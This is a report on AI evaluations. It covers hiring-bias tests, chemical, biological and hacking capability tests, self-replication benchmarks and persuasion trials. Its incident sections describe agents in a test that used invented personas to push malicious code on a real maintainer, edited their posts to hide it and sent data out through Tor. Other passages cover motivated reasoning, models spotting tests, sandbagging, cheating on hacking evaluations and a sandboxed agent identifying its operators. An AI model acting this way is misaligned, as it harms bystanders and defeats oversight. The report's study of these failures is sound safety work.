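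*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) extended An and colleagues' earlier work to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real CVs to test models that had been instructed not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias until the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Gaps across all the experiments reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

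Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

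Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved and ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency department patients. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant effect of race or sex in any of 36 planned tests. Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

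| Study | Models | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Groups other than White | Women |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three text-matching models | White | Men more often than women |
| VoxDev | Five models from 2023 and 2024 | Among men, White in most models | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Several models, with realistic company details | Black | Women |
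| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | White | Men |
| Gao and colleagues | Later models | Black, or no clear gap | Women, or no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training first reversed the bias of older models and then moved models towards neutrality. This fits OpenAI's models, but Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured people who were not White. The early models may have differed more by company than by generation. A gap in favour of a disadvantaged group is also discriminatory, since the decision still changes with a protected trait.

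Most of these studies used names. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models similar statements in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, recommended convicting them more often. Vohra and Ravikiran cite this work as evidence that models respond more favourably to an explicit statement of race than to an indirect sign of it, and warn that their own results may not apply to dialect. A dialect test is harder to interpret than a name test because the wording changes too. Testers need further comparisons, for example with other dialects, to check whether a model is just penalising informal writing.

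### Why the results disagree

GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The two teams also used different CVs and instructions, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes similarly conflicting findings about a single version of ChatGPT. One study found extensive racial and gender bias in its CV screening, while another found neither but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation.

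Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap that Meta's details had created. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gap remained when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the gendered language of postings in male-dominated fields.

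Individual names also affect a model's choices in ways unrelated to race or sex. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. Testers who use only a few names could mistake a quirk like this for racial bias, so they need many names for each group.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect comparable to or larger than any they measured for race or sex. Testers can deal with this by rotating the order, but an employer who pastes applications into a chatbot probably won't do so.

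Models can also identify a paired test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This does not prove that the equal ranks concealed a preference, because the models also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed. To get a more informative result, the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then called it a fairness test only 2% of the time.

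The researchers also planted known biases in some rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It reliably detected the larger ones but not those as small as the effects in dispute. The results are good evidence against large gaps in these five models under these conditions, but a gap of one percentage point could still exist in another model or setting.

### From a model's answer to a lost job

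A well-designed paired test proves that the changed detail caused the change in the model's output, for the prompts and model version tested. This is stronger evidence than most content tests provide. But a name may suggest social class as well as race, so changing it may not isolate the effect of race. The test also does not show what happens once an employer uses the output. A recruiter might ignore the model's score, correct it or never open the applications it ranked last.

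Paired tests also miss discrimination that doesn't depend on the model reacting to race or sex. A model that marks down anyone with a three-year gap in employment would pass a paired test, because it treats men and women with the same gap alike. It could still reject more women, since more women take time off to care for children. US lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others.

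The best-known case on automated hiring, Mobley v. Workday, depends on that idea. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. One of the tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low", according to a court order in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

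In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to bring their age discrimination claims together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the 15,000, and that employers made the decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include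 it. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. A ruling would provide little evidence about LLMs in general, since the disputed features come from two companies and each employer sets them up separately. The case shows how hard it is for applicants to prove this kind of harm. They usually can't tell whether software scored them, and nearly four years after Mobley sued, the two sides still disagree about which applicants it scored.

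### Whether a government institute should run these tests

Paired tests are among the cheapest useful tests available to a government. They need no laboratory or secret information, and one-word answers leave little to interpret. The bias they find can also be reduced. Karvonen and Marks edited the parts of four open models' internal calculations that represented race and gender, which usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Paired tests can also reveal bias that a model's explanations omit. In 63 CVs where changing the race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

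The law is fairly clear that employers in the United States may not base hiring decisions on race, sex, age over 40 or disability, among other traits, whether or not they use software. Connecticut made this explicit in October 2026 with a law that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). HR Dive reported that New York City requires companies to audit automated hiring tools and tell candidates about them. The law is less settled on when a software company is responsible for its customers' decisions, which is part of the dispute in Mobley.

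Employment regulators already have authority over this harm. They can also investigate it better than an institute that sees only the model, because they can ask an employer which features it used, what instructions it gave and whom it rejected. This is the best argument that an institute such as AISI, which has decided not to focus on bias, should leave most of the work to others.

Regulators still need tests that work, and many won't have staff who know how to disguise a test so that a model can't detect it. A government institute could design a shared set of paired tests, run it on major models before release and give the results to regulators. That would take a small team and would not require the institute to judge individual employers. The regulators could then repeat the tests on the products that companies use, with the same settings.

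Tests of other traits would probably add more than another test of Black and White American names. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments in the table measured the effect of age, although Claude 2.0 disfavoured older people in 2023 and age is the basis of the largest group of claims against Workday. Evidence on caste in India is limited and mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

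## Tests of dangerous abilities: weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy

To test what a model is willing to say, a tester might ask it how to pick a lock and record whether it refuses, whereas to test its capability, the tester would give it a lock and see whether it can pick it. If the model refuses during a capability test, the tester doesn't learn what it could do if it tried, so testers often arrange with developers to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

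A score close to the maximum on AIR-Bench means a model is behaving well, but on a hacking test it may mean the model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of whether a model did the right thing, which keeps them from being confused with tests of ability.

How good a score of 60% is depends on how hard the test is, so testers usually compare models with human experts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published many such comparisons in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are now mainly a baseline for judging newer models.

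A capability score also depends on how hard the testers tried. After AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to one model, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. A low score may mean only that nobody has yet found the best way to use the model.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did, which works out at roughly 61% of the marks.

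That is impressive, but the model still lost about 40% of the marks. A novice probably wouldn't notice the mistakes, though a trained biologist might. The expert scores also understate the best that people can do. Most of the experts had PhDs in relevant subjects, but AISI also accepted people with comparable experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. A virologist answering questions in her own speciality would presumably do better.

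AISI also tests whether models can plan an experiment as well as recall facts. It asks them to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Two grading models mark each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked the marks by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

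Experiments often fail even with good instructions, so the institute also tests troubleshooting, meaning advice on what went wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. By late 2025 every leading model AISI tested beat the experts, the best by almost 90%. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe a problem in words.

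Models did worse when they had to design a whole plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them.

None of these tests measures whether somebody could obtain the materials, do the work by hand and avoid attention. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closer. The question sets are better used to choose which models to put through such a trial, because they can be run on every new model, while a trial takes months.

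The danger also depends on the model's protections. In biology, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another, a 40-fold difference in effort. They usually found it much easier to get past protections in other subjects. A successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the answer was correct or that a novice could use it, so a government also needs the capability score.

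Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for freely available protein models, but that further training might undo the effect. A capability test of the original model could therefore miss abilities that someone else adds later.

AISI's published results cover only chemical and biological weapons, two of the five kinds of CBRNE weapon. The trends report gives no scores for radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and no post on the institute's blog up to late October 2026 has a title about them. The institute withholds details of its most sensitive tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it has results for these weapons and keeps them secret or has none. Nuclear weapons may need less attention from AI testers because the material for them is hard to get. That reason doesn't apply to ordinary explosives,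 so the lack of published evidence about them is harder to justify.

### Hacking

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

| Level | Experience required | Example of somebody at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none in cybersecurity | A data analyst |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | An opportunistic cybercriminal |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | A ransomware developer |
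| Expert | At least 10 years | A veteran with deep knowledge of several specialities |

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed 50% on average, and one had completed an expert-level task, the first model to do so. That single success shows that the ability exists, but not that an attacker could rely on it.

The institute also measures progress by task length. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In December 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months or faster.

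In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company, gives the institute's newer estimate of the doubling time as about 4.7 months. At that rate, tasks become almost six times as long in a year, compared with almost three times when the doubling time is eight months. A government that tested models once a year would see much larger gains between tests than it had planned for.

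Short tasks can make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is, because a real attack has many steps and a failure at any of them can end it. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are networks of practice computers that a model must work through. The trends report described one with nine flags to capture. Of the first three, models increasingly reached the easiest but rarely the other two. By early May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

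These results come from closed models, which a company runs on its own computers and can monitor. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and CAISI, the American testing body, later found that the open model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models.

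Tests of closed models are useful even if their developers protect them well. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, anyone may be able to download an open model with a similar ability within about half a year and cheaply remove its protections. The government could use that time to warn hospitals and banks.

### Copying itself and working for longer

Loss of control would be more likely if an AI system could replicate itself or work for a long time without help. Self-replication would make the system hard to switch off.

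AISI tests self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that cover what a model would need to do to spread. It would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), get money and computing power, copy itself to the new computers and keep running there. Success rates on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. By 2025 the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping the copies running.

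RepliBench's tasks are simplified, and to copy itself in the real world a model would have to do them in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would have about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of completing all four in a row. But if it could start again after each failure, ten attempts would give it about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody notices a failed attempt, which RepliBench does not measure. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

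AISI has published no newer overall score for these tasks, but a related exercise in April 2026 suggests how much an agent can learn about its surroundings. Staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite some precautions, the agent worked out who was operating it, identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

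The best-known measure for longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI borrowed this method for its hacking tests. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

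AISI's own software tests had already shown a similar trend. In late 2023, models almost never completed tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. That failure rate is too high for an office to rely on the model, but it might be acceptable to a criminal who can try many targets. Most long tasks are harmless, so a time horizon measures general ability rather than danger. It matters for loss of control because supervisors have more actions to check when an agent can work for days.

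### Agents that attacked real people during a test

In late July 2026 AISI ran a hacking test in which AI agents tried to deceive real people. AISI disclosed this that August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

The test compared two cyber ranges. Staff ran seven models through them a total of 122 times, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. As was normal in the institute's hacking tests, staff also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

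In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to invited organisations, took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is not a reliable rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were connected. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had created.

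In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. The agent submitted the code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

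The agents were active from July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The test itself partly explains this behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI concluded that they were trying to complete the task and that the deception was a by-product. A government body disclosed the incident and blamed some of it on its own decisions, so it seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, which is what some commentators suspected of such incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

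It was also not an isolated event. Anthropic later raised its count of break-ins during its own tests from three to four.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and searched past transcripts for similar behaviour, about 40,000 of them according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs tests.

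These changes, such as limiting an agent's internet access, make tests safer but less like real attacks. Testing without them would be worse, because a testing body that attacks bystanders will soon lose public support.

### What the agents did when they knew better

Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona" during the test, and AISI wanted to know whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

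When an agent's record of its work on a long task grows too long, software replaces the record with a summary and the agent continues from that. The researchers stopped the replay just before the agent submitted the harmful code and added facts to its summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the agent carry on or asked it questions about the attack.

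After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This result matters for how governments design tests, because Mythos 5 behaved much worse during a long, difficult task than its answers to questions suggested. A tester who only asked it questions would have got the right answer and might have concluded that the model was safe.

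The agent's reasons were also often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training too strongly rewarded completing tasks, but they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

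They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
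| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 is the more reassuring, because it mostly gave the reason a tester would hope for. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

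### Models that recognise a test

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, did far better, but they were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that somebody might be testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models would behave as well when they did not suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement.

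A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct, or worse if it concludes that the people and computers around it are fake, since nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person after wrongly reaching the same conclusion. A model that attacks whenever it concludes that its surroundings are fake is dangerous if it is often wrong.

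A model can undermine a capability test by deliberately doing worse than it can, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report found that models could sandbag when told to. The institute found no signs of unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests, but the search relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that didn't reveal its intention there. Detection was also less accurate on complex tasks, where deliberate failures look much like genuine ones.

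Testing before release can miss worrying behaviour because it is short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for 24 hours before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A government that gets a model for a few weeks before release has the same problem, so it needs a way to keep monitoring the model after release.

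### Practice networks and real ones

A model that does well on a practice network may fail against a real one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's practice networks had no defenders responding to attacks, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute has concluded that practice networks without defences will soon no longer distinguish between the best models.

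Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a fault in the exercise raises its score without showing the skill the exercise was meant to measure. Somebody therefore has to read the transcripts, or search them with software, before a minister relies on the result.

Other errors make scores too low. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. Real targets, such as the systems with weak passwords in Anthropic's accidental break-ins, can also be easier than practice ones. A model could therefore do better or worse in a real attack than its score on a practice network suggests, and a government should check that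 score against records of actual attacks.

### Whether anybody can test for loss of control

The evidence so far concerns abilities and behaviours that loss of control would require. Models have become better at hacking, at parts of self-replication and at long tasks, and some have deceived strangers to finish a job. A catastrophe would need more than this. One simple way to set it out is as a product:

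**Chance of catastrophe = A × B × C × D**

- A is the chance that a model has the necessary abilities.
- B is the chance that it uses them against people's wishes, if it has them.
- C is the chance that it then gets past the defences.
- D is the chance that people can't regain control afterwards.

Capability tests provide evidence about A, and propensity tests about B, though neither gives the probability itself. Even perfect knowledge of A and B would leave the whole risk very uncertain. If two officials otherwise agree, but one puts D at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000, their estimates of the whole risk differ by a factor of 1,000, and no existing test could show which is right.

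Capability tests are much better at ruling out a catastrophe. If A is close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, whatever the other numbers are. This was a good reason not to worry much about the 2023 models, which failed nearly all of the self-replication tasks. But the argument weakens each time a model passes another test, and a government that has relied on it will then need evidence about B, C and D.

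Some of C and D can be tested on a small scale. In the July incident, AISI took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing and less than an hour to stop them. An institute could stage exercises that measure both times. It could also test the software that companies use to watch their own agents, as AISI's Control Red Team has begun to do. These tests are as practical as a hacking test, and they cover whether people can regain control, the part of the definition that tests of ability leave out.

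The exercises would reveal less about an AI system that was more capable than the people supervising it. The agents in July did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so the fact that staff could stop them quickly is weak evidence that staff could stop a system that resisted. Loss of control seems partly testable, with the least certainty about the worst cases.

Existential risk is an outcome, so nobody can test for it directly. The tests for two of its possible causes, an engineered pandemic and loss of control, have almost nothing in common. The first needs a virologist and the second needs a specialist in AI agents, so a programme that put "existential risk" on its list of tests would still have to decide which cause to test for.

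A risk that nobody can test directly can still belong in a scientific programme, because researchers can test its possible precursors. NASA could not launch a thousand space shuttles to count the explosions, but its engineers could test how a rubber seal behaved in the cold. They knew how the shuttle worked and which part worried them, whereas researchers who choose precursors of an AI catastrophe are partly guessing. *Declare and Justify* raised this problem about early abilities in general, and it is more serious when the outcome has never happened.

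Considering existential risk still helps decide which abilities to test. Few people would fund a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer if the worst result were higher computing costs. A government that takes the risk seriously should test whether models can help with pathogens, hack, replicate themselves and evade supervision, and it should practise switching agents off. Each of these tests can produce a result that someone can act on.

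## Randomised trials with people: persuasion and weapons uplift

Testing a model by itself doesn't show how its output affects what people believe or can do. A model may write a stirring speech that changes nobody's mind, or give correct laboratory advice that a beginner can't follow. Researchers measure these effects with randomised trials, much like those doctors use to test medicines.

### How a trial measures uplift

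Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that uses the model or a control group that does not. In a weapons trial, one group attempts a task with the model and the control group attempts it with only the internet. In a persuasion trial, one group talks with a model that argues for a political position and the control group does not. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in skill, age and opinions, so any difference in results too large to be luck can be attributed to the model.

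In weapons trials, the result is the uplift:

**Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative**

Suppose 30% of novices succeed with a model, 25% succeed with the internet and none succeed without either. The uplift is 5 percentage points, not 30, because an attacker without the model would still have the internet. The baseline changes once anyone can download a capable open model, because a new model then gives an attacker uplift only if it helps more than the open one.

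Uplift can be zero, or negative if a model confidently gives bad advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence may not show.

### A small trial, worked through

In an invented example, researchers give 75 novices a model and 75 others only the internet. Nine people in the first group complete the task (12%) and six in the second (8%), so the uplift is 4 percentage points. Somebody could truthfully report that the model made novices 50% more likely to succeed, although the difference is three people.

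To see how much luck could matter, the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data:

1. Standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 75 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points
2. Margin = 1.96 × 4.9 ≈ 9.6 points
3. Interval = 4 ± 9.6, or from −5.6 to 13.6 points

At the bottom of this range, the model lowers novices' success rate. At the top, it raises the rate from 8% to almost 22%, which would alarm a government. The researchers would have to call the result "not statistically significant" because the range includes zero, but the trial doesn't rule out a large effect.

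If the success rates stayed the same, each group would need about 430 people for the interval to exclude zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, each group would need nearly 900. No published weapons trial is close to that size, but several persuasion trials are much larger.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest persuasion study, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run by AISI and several universities. AISI's director says it was the institute's first paper in the journal *Science* (Beaumont, *Our 2025 year in review*, 2025).

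Each volunteer rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, such as immigration, housing or healthcare. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although volunteers could have left much sooner and still been paid.

Four leading models moved people's answers by between 8.6 points (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o) and 11.8 points (the March 2025 version) on the agreement scale, compared with the control group. An 11.8-point effect does not mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

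The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
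| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring propaganda to each voter, a common worry about AI, had the smallest effect in the table. Picking replies with a second model worked even for a small version of Llama that can run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A government that chose which systems to test by the computing power used in training would miss a model like this one.

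### Persuasion and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims by the models. They rated 81% as accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims in each conversation, and nearly 30% would be inaccurate.

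The number of claims a model made, true or false, was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, and the evidence suggests that they were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A government that tests for disinformation by counting false statements could pass a model that changes many people's minds with true but one-sided facts. Political campaigns have always chosen facts that suit them, so whether this is a harm depends on who is using the model and whether they are open about it.

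### A changed opinion and a changed election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four persuasion experiments run during real campaigns: the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Volunteers exchanged a few messages with a model that supported one side.

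In an experiment on the US presidential election with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually see from video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the models' claims were not always accurate, and were less accurate when a model argued for right-wing positions.

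None of this shows that a chatbot has changed the result of an election. The volunteers knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information worked best, but they don't know how many people would choose to have one outside a survey.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the effect on an election depends on how many voters talk with the chatbot. Suppose an election has a million voters, a campaign persuades 2% of them to talk with its chatbot, and 3 in every 100 of those people change their vote. The chatbot changes 600 votes, or 200 if only a third of the effect lasts until polling day. If half of all voters talked with it, it would change 15,000 votes before any fading. The trials provide reasonable evidence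 about how much a conversation persuades people, but almost none about how many people will have one.

Newer studies have moved a little closer to real politics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested persuasion on real British petitions and charity donations as well as opinions. The researchers told the models to get people to sign a petition without revealing that aim, which is closer to how a dishonest campaign would behave. But signing a petition is quick and takes less effort than voting.

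In the immigration experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people talked with one of four models and others watched a video of a human advocate. This comparison resembles the uplift calculation, because a campaign without a chatbot would still have speakers and advertisements. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the conversation could last more than eight minutes, so any advantage for a chatbot might come partly from the extra time.

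Chatbots may also influence people without being told to. The AI Security Institute has seen people increasingly use AI to research political issues. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain two parties' tax plans has chosen to have the conversation and may trust the answer more than an advertisement. We can learn little about this from the large trials above, because their models had instructions to take a side.

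### Weapons trials on paper

The first weapons trials asked people to write plans, because a written plan can't hurt anybody. In a study published in January 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 36 experts, students and novices plan biological attacks. Some could use the internet and one of two language models, and the rest could use only the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the result partly reflected the models' safeguards.

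In the same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. The trial used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Compared with the internet alone, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but these differences were not significant either. Both studies tested models that are now far behind the best, so they are useful mainly as history.

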